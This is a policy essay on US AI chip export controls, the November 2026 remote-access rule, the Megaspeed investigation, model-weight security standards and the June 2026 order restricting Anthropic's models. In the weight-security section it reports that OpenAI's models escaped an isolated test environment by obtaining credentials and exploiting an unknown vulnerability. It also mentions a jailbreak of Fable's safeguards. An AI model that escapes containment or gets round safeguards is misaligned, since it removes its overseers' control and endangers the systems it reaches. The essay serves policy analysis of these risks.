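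On 30 November Nvidia announced that foreign companies renting out its chips would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its location-checking software. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the software is free. It already covers more than 100,000 chips, but Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start or what would happen to a company that refused. The software relies on signed reports from the chips, a feature Nvidia supports only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin. It would therefore miss the H100s and H200s that, by Epoch's estimate, made up most of the chips smuggled in 2024.

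The announcement came three days before Jensen Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang repeated his admission about smuggled chips there but maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the export rules. His admission makes it harder to argue that the existing system is enough. It is also harder to argue that location checks will drive customers away now that Nvidia has introduced its own requirement. But the policy is voluntary, so Nvidia can withdraw it at any time, and it gives senators a reason to ask for less.

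### Checks that would bind American developers too

Hawks and safety advocates make much the same public case for the bill. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, cites $2.5 billion of smuggled chips and China's pursuit of leadership in AI. The Action Fund says that without location checks, BIS must either restrict exports broadly, which pushes buyers towards Chinese chips, or approve more exports and accept more smuggling. With the checks, it argues, America can sell more chips and keep its AI dominant. The bill's opening section similarly gives "streamlined and larger shipments" to partner countries as a hoped-for result. This case appeals even to people who want other countries to depend on American chips, but a safety advocate who wants fewer chips in the world has little reason to welcome larger shipments.

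Proposals for international agreements show where the two groups' aims differ. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) sets out what governments would need if they decided to restrain AI. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risk of losing control of AI. His plan would ban training runs above a set amount of computing, move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track new chips from the factory. Each government would apply these rules at home and let rivals check that it had. An American company could then lose permission to train a model, and Chinese inspectors might visit its data centre. Most hawks want to stop China from getting the chips and don't want to give it a say in how Americans use theirs.

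The two projects still overlap a good deal. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight detailed proposals for international agreements and found that seven included a registry of chip locations. They expect that as dangerous models need less computing power, the search for hidden chips will be the first part of an agreement to fail, because smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings. Satellites can reliably find sites with more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents but may miss smaller ones.

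By Epoch's median estimate, the chips already smuggled into China would fill 66 sites of that size. One such site, running at 40% of its top speed, could reach the diffusion rule's training threshold of 10²⁶ operations in a little under ten months. Each chip that BIS keeps out of the black market now leaves treaty inspectors one fewer to find later, so stopping smuggling helps with an agreement even if the people doing it would never support one.

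Verifying a treaty would also require knowing what the chips were doing, which location checks can't show. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assessed 20 ways of using hardware to monitor or limit AI. The ones most useful for verifying a treaty were the least developed. One would build a tamper-resistant meter into each chip to count its operations. Another would produce mathematical proof of how a developer had trained a model, without revealing its secrets.

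The meter is still years from wide use. H100s already count operations, but the counters are meant for finding faults, and an owner could tamper with them through the chip's firmware. A secure version might take up less than 1% of the chip. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to 4 years and that replacing enough old chips would take another 4 years. If work had begun when Ansari wrote in April 2026, the meters would be in wide use between late 2031 and 2034. Many safety advocates expect to need an agreement before then, and it would have to rely on inspectors, power measurements and, if those failed, switching chips off.

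Trust is also a problem. Export enforcement only requires Washington to trust the servers and the keys. But China would hardly accept evidence from a system that an American company designed and could secretly alter, just as Washington would not accept evidence from a Chinese one. Ansari discusses security designs that anyone can examine, which could help both countries trust the same chip. The dispute over the H20 suggests this would be difficult, since Beijing was already treating the possibility of a tracking feature as a threat.

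The Chip Security Act would do only part of what these researchers want. It covers chips that go abroad, so it would give BIS no record of the far larger number in American data centres. The 2025 version would have made Commerce study workload verification (ways of checking what a chip is being used for), but the March 2026 version dropped that requirement. The change matters little to the hawks, who mainly need to know whether a chip is in China, but for safety researchers it removed the part of the bill closest to what a treaty would require.

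## The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips

A location check can confirm that a chip is still in Singapore while a developer in Shanghai is renting it. For years US export law generally allowed such rentals. A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for large rentals to Chinese companies, and for many chip exports to five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Most hawks had wanted to end these rentals. Safety advocates were less united, because some would rather Chinese companies rented chips than bought them.

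### Why renting was legal

Export controls apply to goods, software and technology that cross a border or change hands abroad. BIS concluded in January 2009 that the controls did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, and it repeated this in 2014. A data centre could therefore give a customer remote access to chips that would have required a licence to ship to that customer, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

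An AI developer has little need to be near its chips. It can send training data to Malaysia, train a model there and download the weights. Since November 2023, a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary had needed a licence to buy advanced chips. But a Malaysian company could buy the same chips without a licence and rent them to the Chinese company. The diffusion rule would have limited rentals for frontier training, but BIS never enforced it.

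### What needs a licence

The new rule controls the chips rather than the rental service. Anyone who exports advanced chips, or transfers them abroad, needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. Morrison Foerster explains that these are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

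Under export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness when someone deliberately avoids the facts. A chip seller therefore can't protect itself by not asking who a data centre's customers are.

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. For the H200, that comes to:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

A data centre can therefore provide up to 757 H200s, or about 300 Blackwell chips, to Chinese companies without a licence. That leaves room for small customers but not for anyone training a leading model, because 757 H200s running at 40% of top speed would take more than ten years to reach the 10²⁶ operations that the diffusion rule used to identify frontier models.

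BIS also counts "linked data centres" together, meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. Otherwise an operator could divide a cluster of 10,000 H200s among 14 buildings and stay under the limit in each. A Chinese company could still rent small clusters from unconnected operators. These would work well enough for answering users' questions but poorly for training one large model, because there would be no fast links between them.

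An operator that starts serving Chinese companies after its chips arrive needs a licence if it exceeds the limit. This applies even if the chips are built into a foreign server, because BIS has ruled out the usual exemption for foreign products with a small share of American parts.

The rule exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). This spares a large and mostly harmless business. But the same chips can also train a language model, so someone has to check that the customer is actually using them for recommendations.

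The table applies the rule to a few cases, assuming the data centre has no other Chinese customers.

| Transaction | Licence needed? |
| --- | --- |
| A Malaysian company imports H200s for Malaysian customers | Yes, because of the country |
| An American cloud company ships H200s to its own site in Malaysia for local customers | No, but the exporter must report monthly |
| A Japanese data centre buys 1,000 H200s to rent to a Chinese AI developer | Yes, because of the customer |
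| It buys only 500 for that developer | No |
| It buys 1,000 for a Chinese shop's product recommendations | No, if the exemption applies |
| It buys 100,000 for a French AI developer | No |

Data centres already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". This threat should work on an operator that wants to buy the next generation of chips, but less well on one that already has all the chips it needs. BIS also makes claims about whether earlier rentals were legal. Morrison Foerster calls these claims contestable, and operators who relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions have good reason to contest them.

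### Licences for five countries

The other main change is that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had found a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion in those countries. All five were in the diffusion rule's middle group. The new requirement doesn't bring back the 2025 country caps, and BIS formally repealed most of the diffusion rule in the same document.

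Buyers with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter files its monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor. This may also reduce smuggling, since a large American company has more to lose from smuggling. American companies still cannot rent freely to China, because the licence requirement for data centres with Chinese customers also applies to American companies abroad.

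Smugglers can get around a list of five countries by moving to a sixth. According to Stan, the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or additions to its export blacklist.

### The Megaspeed investigation

The rule came out during a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company that had bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. US officials suspect it of passing chips to Chinese companies. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes a different suspicion, that Megaspeed sold those companies remote access. Smuggling chips into China was already illegal, but renting them out from Singapore or Malaysia generally was not. If Megaspeed mostly rented chips out, estimates of smuggling that include its purchases are too high, but the argument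 for the November rule is stronger.

Megaspeed began as the overseas arm of a Chinese video game developer and took its present name in 2023. Its assets grew about 90-fold in the following year, to almost $3 billion, according to the Associated Press's *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025 as company conducts internal probe* (2026). Singapore's government says that Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman, was Megaspeed's chief executive and one of the people who controlled it. She is not related to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive.

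The Department of Justice (2026) set out the official timeline in a joint statement with the Commerce Department on 17 November:

- **2024:** Commerce began investigating Megaspeed for possible export violations.
- **May 2025:** Investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to the company.
- **June 2025:** Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. BIS agents and Singaporean police visited Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang.
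- **Afterwards:** The Justice Department took over the lead in a criminal investigation.

The two departments said they were correcting inaccurate reports. The New York Times had reported that Commerce halted its inquiry after Nvidia's lawyer intervened, according to *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (Public Trust Tracker, 2026) gives more of the newspaper's account, most of which comes from unnamed officials. The officials said Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators in August 2025, citing permission from Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book". The joint statement doesn't mention the lawyer, so both accounts could be partly right.

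Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says its business is lawful, that it has cooperated with BIS inspections and that Alice Huang left in August 2025. It has also hired outside lawyers to investigate. Singaporean authorities questioned Huang and withheld her passport. They found too little evidence that she had committed a crime, though they suspected her of giving inaccurate information to play down her role.

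### Huang's departure and return

Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November 2026, after admitting an affair with Alice Huang. The New York Times had reported that American officials believed she was a Chinese spy, recruited to influence Nvidia to make more advanced chips available to China. The attorney general, Todd Blanche, said the same day that his department had not reached a conclusion about the allegation, and Beijing rejected it. Nobody has publicly proved the allegation. Three Republican House chairmen nevertheless wrote of "a potential Chinese intelligence asset" in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Jensen Huang and NVIDIA Agree to Appear Before Congress* (2026).

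Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said it didn't matter to him whether she was a spy. He wanted to know whether Nvidia had a culture of obeying export restrictions or had pushed "seemingly illicit sales" to raise revenue. He also urged the board to look outside the company for a new chief executive. Eight days later, the board unanimously reinstated Huang. Nvidia said the board had received input from senior US government officials and was confident that his return posed no national security risk. It also set up a committee of independent directors on export controls. An independent investigation of the reported intelligence effort against Huang continued.

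House committees questioned Huang in private for most of 1 December. Mast accused him of "wilful blindness", according to CBS News' *Jensen Huang's testimony showed "willful blindness" over national security risks*. This matters legally because, under the export rules, deliberately avoiding the facts can count as knowing them. Bot Mutiny's *Jensen Huang Questioned 12 Hours; Republicans Cite Evasion* (2026), which summarises a BBC report, says Huang denied wrongdoing in his prepared remarks. Moolenaar, who chairs the House China committee, did not believe Huang's account of when he learned that Megaspeed was on Nvidia's no-sell list.

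At the Senate hearing two days later, Tim Scott, the Banking Committee's Republican chairman, objected to the renting of chips as well as smuggling. He said Chinese developers were reportedly using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and called this "unacceptable", according to the transcript from Hendrix. BIS had already put all three countries on its list.

On 6 December Blanche went further in Nvidia's defence. *Blanche says DOJ probes Nvidia ‘because of who they are’, not crimes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports him as saying that the department had no evidence of a crime by Nvidia or Huang, and that the investigations involving Nvidia arose from its position and the companies it dealt with. He called Nvidia cooperative and blamed brokers who had lied and falsified records to get servers into China. Megaspeed and other companies remained under investigation.

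### Who wrote the rule

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the rule, it said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan they had never seen BIS issue a rule it had not written.

The White House may have lost confidence in BIS, whose head, Kessler, was at the centre of the reports about the stalled inquiry. BIS may also have wanted the industry to know whom to blame. There is little direct evidence for either explanation. Treasury Secretary Bessent criticised Nvidia the day before the rule went on public display, which at least shows that he wanted stricter compliance.

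Commerce was already working on the problem before the scandal. BIS had asked for comments on cloud services in 2023, and The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported before the release that the department was finishing a rule on remote access. So the scandal probably explains the rule's timing better than its origin. It may also have made the rule tougher, though that would be hard to establish without the earlier drafts.

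### Whether to rent or to sell

The essay *Export Controls Are AI Safety* would let Chinese companies rent chips, with monitoring, but not buy them. The November rule does almost the opposite. BIS still considers applications to ship H200s to mainland China case by case, but it has restricted the rental of the same chips elsewhere.

The case for renting is that the owner of a data centre keeps some control. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 H200s for 30 days. The owner can calculate from its billing records, without looking at the customer's data, that the customer performed at most about 2.6 × 10²⁵ 16-bit operations, roughly a quarter of the diffusion rule's threshold. If the customer asks for ten times as many chips, the owner can ask questions or refuse. Someone who has sold the chips usually doesn't get this information.

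Billing records don't show what a model is for, though. A model that predicts how proteins fold and a model that helps design a pathogen could use the same number of chips for the same time. To tell them apart, the chips' owner would have to inspect the training data or test the finished model, and few Chinese companies would want to give an American company that much access to their most valuable work.

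The owner can cut off a rental at any time, but a customer who has already downloaded the finished weights can still run them on Chinese chips. Hawks therefore see little difference between renting and selling chips for training. A model trained in Malaysia is just as useful to the Chinese military as one trained in Shanghai. Renting also frees Huawei's scarce chips for customers that no foreign data centre would accept, such as the military itself.

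Monitoring also requires an owner that wants to know what its customers are doing. If the allegations against Megaspeed are true, it was especially unsuited to this job. American ownership would help, but a cloud company earns money from large customers and may not look hard for reasons to turn them away. A monitoring scheme would need mandatory reports to a government and penalties for omissions. Sastry and colleagues' proposal that cloud companies report large training runs would be a start.

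Safety advocates disagree about renting chips partly because they want different things from chip controls. Those who want to slow China down, so that American developers have time for caution, should mostly agree with the hawks, as Anthropic did in 2025. Those who care more about seeing what developers are doing have better reasons to prefer renting. So do those who hope to trade access for an agreement on AI, because the United States could withdraw rented chips if China broke its promises, but couldn't get back chips it had sold. But China might refuse to depend on access that Washington could end overnight.

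People who want China to depend on American technology could also support renting, since it keeps Chinese developers writing software for Nvidia's chips. Renting avoids some of the objections to selling H200s because the hardware stays outside China. But Beijing could discourage rentals, as it discouraged H200 purchases.

The November rule could satisfy some people on both sides, depending on how officials use the licences. If they refuse nearly every application, the rule will amount to the ban hawks want. If they approve some on condition that the operator reports large training runs and can stop them, it will be closer to the arrangement the essay recommends. Chinese companies would still be training on American chips under such a compromise, so hawks would have little reason to accept it.

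### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress had been working on the same problem through the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department control remote access directly, as it controls exports. The House passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate had not acted on it by early December. Negotiators left it out of the 2026 defence bill.

The bill would still be useful to hawks even though BIS now has a rule. The rule depends on someone exporting a chip or transferring it abroad, so it doesn't seem to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Texas from an owner who bought them in the United States. It also has limited force against chips already abroad, because the main threat to their owners is losing future supplies. Legislation could cover access to both groups of chips, and it would settle whether BIS can regulate cloud computing, which the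 agency's earlier opinions put in doubt.

However, a later administration could choose not to use the power to control access. To prevent that, Congress would have to require the controls.

For safety advocates, the bill could do harm or good in the Texas example, depending on how Commerce used its new power. If Commerce pushed Chinese customers out of American data centres, where the government can most easily watch them, some would turn to owners who scrutinise their customers less. If it required monitoring instead, advocates of renting would gain a legal tool they currently lack.

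### Third-country controls without a safety argument

BIS had justified the diffusion rule partly on safety grounds. Eighteen months after abandoning it, the Trump administration brought back licences for five of the same countries, for a different reason. The new rule, as quoted by Johnson, aims to undermine the ability of companies in "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips. The administration now calls these "super intelligence" chips, but it uses "super intelligence" for AI generally, so the name isn't evidence that officials fear losing control of AI.

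This reason shaped what the rule covers. Data centres and chip exporters have to investigate who owns and controls their customers, but the aim Johnson quotes gives them no reason to ask whether a customer's model is dangerous. In the table's last example, a French developer rents 100,000 chips without a licence. A safety rule would more naturally start with the largest training runs, whoever ran them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July belonged to an American company, and the November rule would not have applied to them.

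Safety advocates still gained something from the rule, whatever the officials' motives, because a Chinese developer that can't rent a large cluster is less likely to train a frontier model. The rule also gives BIS more information about who uses advanced chips in Southeast Asia. But the advocates had little influence over the details, since the administration didn't need their argument to justify acting.

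The scandal also created support that may not last. Lawmakers from both parties were angry with Nvidia in November, but within weeks the board had reinstated Huang and the attorney general had said there was no evidence that he or Nvidia had committed a crime. BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027. If prosecutors never charge Megaspeed, the five countries can complain that they are being punished for one company's unproven conduct. A stronger argument for the rule is that large rentals to China were generally legal before November, so the reason for restricting them never depended on anyone being a criminal or a spy.

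## Securing model weights, and the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models

Chip controls don't protect a model that an American company has already trained. Anyone who copies its weights can skip the training run, so China hawks and AI safety advocates both want companies to guard them better. Their alliance on weight security draws less public debate than the one on chips, because most of the work happens inside companies and no exporter loses sales. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreigner could use two of Anthropic's models. The order concerned access to running models rather than stolen weights, and people in both groups criticised it.

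### What weight security asks of a company

The usual scale for weight security comes from a 2024 RAND report, for which researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies. The researchers concentrated on weights partly because an engineer can carry other secrets, such as a model's design, in their head. Weights take up terabytes, and most people who use them don't need to be able to copy them. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) summarises the scale's five security levels (SL).

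| Level | Attackers that the defences should probably stop |
| --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state-level hackers on a standard operation |
| SL5 | The best state-level hackers on a top-priority operation |

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, describe what the highest level would take. They wrote their draft for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with AI companies and government specialists. They imagine an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, spending years and up to $1 billion on the job. To stop it, a company would have to:

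- cut the network on which it develops and trains models off from all outside networks;
- keep its most sensitive weights in "weight enclaves", each inside a single building and running only code that has passed testing and carries an approved signature;
- physically limit how fast data can leave an enclave;
- build to US government standards for rooms that hold highly classified intelligence, with shielding against stray radio signals;
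- vet staff in five tiers and require two people to authorise critical operations on the weights.

The limit on outgoing data, like the one in the diffusion rule, is there in case the other defenses fail. A thief with a 10-gigabit connection could copy a terabyte of weights in about 13 minutes. At 10 kilobytes a second, it would take more than three years, and the model would probably be out of date by then.

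A limit that low is hard to combine with selling access to the model. Suppose a data centre sends 10,000 users 200 bytes of text a second each, or 2 megabytes a second in total. At that rate, a thief who could disguise the weights as answers would have a terabyte in about six days. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proposes checking the model's outputs to slow secret copying from minutes or hours to days or years. Thiergart and colleagues largely avoid the problem by designing their isolated network for training and for the company's own use. They expect companies to earn more by using their most valuable models for internal research than by serving customers with them.

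Security on this scale would slow research. Staff would have to move large files between enclaves on encrypted drives, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues also doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough without the government's help. If they are right, the government would gain some influence over who works on the most advanced AI.

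They also treat an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the company as a kind of insider threat, though they leave specific defences for later drafts. This is mainly a safety advocate's worry, but the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 made it less hypothetical. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models got out of a test environment the company believed was isolated, by obtaining credentials and finding an unknown vulnerability. Many of the defences against foreign spies would also help contain such a model, so hawks and safety advocates can ask for the same ones.

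### How well companies guard weights now

Companies' security is uneven, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Some developers have committed to stopping crime syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to SL3, while others have made no public commitment. The most capable attackers might be able to get into today's AI data centres. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops, though companies were likely to confine the weights to data centres.

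As of December 2025, no theft of a model's weights had been publicly confirmed. This is only mildly reassuring, since a good intelligence service would try to leave no trace. RAND counts one or two irreversible leaks of models that were among the best of their time, citing models from Meta and the French company Mistral. In both cases the company had already shared the model with selected outsiders, so the leaks are weak evidence of how well a company can protect weights it keeps to itself.

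The SL5 Task Force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. That may be late, given two forecasts that Thiergart and colleagues cite: OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028, and Amodei has said AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation alone. It takes years to construct secure buildings and to design chips with the right protections. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on a separate processor for some of their memory protection, and their security design does not cover physical attacks. Supporters of weight security therefore need Nvidia's cooperation, although many of them are fighting the company over exports.

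Weight security also doesn't cover the methods used to train the models. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways this knowledge can leak, and notes that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen is sometimes enough. Hawks should care about this as much as about weights, because a rival with enough chips could use the methods to train its own models. A terrorist group without a large computing cluster would get much less use from the methods than from a finished model.

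### Who supports it, and what the law requires

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) gives both groups' reasons for guarding weights. A rival that stole them could wipe out years of technological advantage and intensify the race. It could also remove the model's safeguards and distribute an unrestricted version.

Some people have also worked on both chip controls and weight security. Jason Matheny, who worked on chip controls in the Biden White House, co-wrote RAND's 2023 interim report on securing weights. Those who helped with the SL5 draft include Anthropic's deputy security chief Jason Clinton, OpenAI's security chief Dane Stuckey, and former National Security Agency (NSA) cybersecurity director Rob Joyce. Thiergart and colleagues caution that those who helped do not necessarily endorse the result.

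In June 2025 the House China committee's two leaders, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi, backed the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, a bill to direct the NSA to write a "playbook" for protecting advanced AI from theft by foreign states. The following month, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended that defence, homeland security and intelligence agencies help AI developers guard against hackers and insiders. In the defence act passed that December, Congress told the Defense Department to develop security requirements for contractors that supply it with AI.

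None of these measures sets a minimum level of weight security for every frontier developer. A playbook is advice, and the Pentagon's requirements would apply only to its contractors. Some states make large developers publish their security practices but let the companies choose them. The 2025 export control on weights is no longer in effect. Security for most frontier weights now depends on the developer's own promises, which it can rewrite, and its interest in keeping its property.

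The broad support for these measures is therefore weak evidence of a strong alliance, since almost anyone can support an NSA playbook that AI companies can ignore without penalty.

### How the two alliances differ

| | Chip controls | Weight security |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who pays | Chipmakers and the customers they can't serve | AI developers, in money and slower research |
| Who has most reason to resist | Nvidia and its foreign customers | AI developers, if the rules become compulsory |
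| Which other countries matter | Those that make chips and equipment, or that chips pass through | Those whose data centres hold copies of the weights |
| Can outsiders check? | Partly, by counting chips | Hardly, without access to the company |
| Can anyone reverse a loss? | Partly, because chips age and need servicing | No, because a copy can last indefinitely |

Nobody profits from weak weight security the way Nvidia profits from chip exports, so weight security has no obvious opponent with billions of dollars at stake. But its strongest supporters in industry would also have to implement it. Anthropic can ask for tighter chip controls at Nvidia's expense, while compulsory SL5 would slow Anthropic's own research. The SL5 Task Force, which needs the companies' cooperation, describes its mission as giving them the option of reaching SL5 and does not call for a law requiring it.

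Companies have a reason to protect their weights anyway, but not as much as the public might want. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) models a company deciding how to release a dangerous model:

company's payoff = profit − χ × harm to society

Here χ (chi) is the share of the harm that the company suffers. If χ is 0.1, the company ignores nine-tenths of the harm. The same applies to theft. A company will spend money to stop a competitor copying its product, but it wouldn't suffer most of the harm if a thief used the model to attack hospitals. Safety advocates can use this reasoning to argue for compulsory standards, and so can hawks if they count America's lost advantage as part of the harm.

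Weight security is also hard for outsiders to judge. Estimates of chip smuggling are rough, but they draw on customs records, court cases and dealers' listings, and weight theft leaves no similar evidence. RAND accepts that companies can't responsibly publish all the details of their defences, which is one reason it proposed common security levels. An inspector could certify that a company meets SL4 without revealing how. Until somebody does this, voters and legislators have no good way to tell whether a company is secure or has just been lucky.

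Stolen weights matter less over time to China hawks who care about America's lead, because American companies keep building better models. Safety advocates have less reason to relax. If a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, it can still do so after its maker has replaced it, and each year more people will have computers that can run it.

Hawks mostly want to secure American models, wherever the data centres are, while safety advocates should want Chinese developers to guard dangerous models as well, since a terrorist could steal one from either country. That would mean sharing some security advice with China, and hawks are unlikely to want to help Chinese companies keep secrets from American intelligence.

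### Distillation and published weights

Distillation bypasses weight security because it doesn't require access to the weights. A rival opens accounts, collects an enormous number of the model's answers, and trains its own model on them. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Anthropic has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek have extracted capabilities from its models this way. Even a perfectly guarded enclave for the weights would not prevent this, because the company still has to send answers to its customers.

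Distillation also weakens chip controls, since better training data lets a developer train better models with the chips it has. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which organised the 2025 letter supporting the GAIN AI Act, has linked distillation to chip sales. A developer still needs chips to train on copied answers, so selling H200s to a company that distils American models makes the copying more useful. Hawks and safety advocates can both make this argument, and it gives people whose main concern is protecting models a reason to care about chip exports.

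Commey's model helps to show how much weight security can achieve while other routes stay open. Each route to a comparable model has a rate, meaning roughly the chance per year that it succeeds. If the routes are independent and their rates stay constant, the average wait is:

average wait in years = 1 ÷ (sum of the rates)

Commey starts by assuming a total rate of 0.95 for a capable adversary, which gives a wait of about 12.6 months. Suppose, using an invented split for illustration, that 0.2 of this rate comes from theft, 0.45 from distillation and 0.3 from similar models that other developers publish. Perfect weight security would remove the 0.2 and lengthen the wait to 16 months, a gain of less than four months. Weight security is worth much more when the easier routes are closed. If distillation had already been stopped, the same security would lengthen the wait from 24 months to 40.

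Published weights are the hardest route to close, because the developer chooses to give them away. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which it planned to publish in full. Woodward and Rogoyski report on British and American government institutes' tests of its hacking ability.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full control of the target, out of 41 recent browser-engine flaws | 0 | 20 on average |
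| Steps completed in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 17 on average | 28.5 on average |
| Complete attacks on that network, out of 10 attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so the comparison shows what someone who stole the weights might get, not what an ordinary customer gets. By that measure, a hacker would still have gained much more in July from stealing a leading American model than from downloading K3. But K3 could sometimes break into a weakly defended network on its own, and neither chip controls nor better security at Anthropic could undo its release.

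The alliance is also most likely to disagree about publishing weights. The AI Action Plan encouraged American companies to publish models, partly so that the world would build on American ones instead of Chinese ones. A hawk might accept this for models that give China nothing new. Safety advocates have more reason to object as models become more dangerous. RAND takes no general position on publication, but says that developers should weigh whether a model's risks justify controlling access to it. Once they publish the weights, guarding their own copy is pointless.

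### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was the public version and had strong safeguards against hacking and other misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners, for use in defending computer systems.

Three days later, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to turn the models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately.

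Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate cause of the order was a report that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards. If Fable's safeguards failed, anyone with an account would in effect have Mythos.

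Concern about Chinese access may have been another reason for the order. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites an unnamed person who said that officials also suspected a China-linked group of having used Mythos. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) adds that Washington worried about a partner with close ties to China, reportedly a South Korean telecoms company. This concern is typical of China hawks, and it explains an order that exempted Americans much better than a concern about failing safeguards does, since American criminals could exploit those failures too.

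Anthropic and the order's defenders disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, who had left his White House post, said it could make a "cyber weapon" usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company for not taking the request seriously enough. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only minor flaws. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reports that weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. In the one case where Fable had written code to exploit a flaw, every other model Anthropic tested could also do so.

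If those tests are right, this jailbreak gave hackers almost nothing new. But the tests were Anthropic's own, and the company had a lot of revenue at stake. They also don't show that Fable was safe from other jailbreaks. Mowshowitz points out in his newsletter that Britain's AI Security Institute had already found a more substantial jailbreak before the release and was making progress towards one that would work broadly.

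### Theft of weights and access to a running model

The June order would not have affected a thief who had already copied Mythos. Amazon's jailbreak was a separate problem that better weight security would not have addressed.

| Danger | Does guarding the weights help? | Does restricting access help? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A spy copies the weights | Yes | No |
| A customer gets round the safeguards | No | Only if the restriction covers that customer |
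| A rival distils the model | No | Yes, by making answers harder to collect |
| Someone runs a published model | No | No |

Unwanted access to a hosted model is much easier to correct than theft of its weights, because the company can close an account, repair a safeguard or switch the whole model off, as Anthropic did within hours. It can't do any of this to a stolen copy. The June order therefore used the government's strongest measure against a danger that the company could still control.

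The difference also matters legally. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) separates three things an export control might cover: the weights, particular dangerous outputs, and any use of the running model. Rozenshtein thinks export controls fit the weights best, because the weights are the technology itself. But a control on weights alone would hardly have affected ordinary customers, who never receive them. It would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign staff, including some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

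### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which Commerce sends to tell a single company that certain exports now need a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce had often sent such letters to sellers of chips and chipmaking equipment. Those letters named particular customers, whereas this one covered every foreigner in the world.

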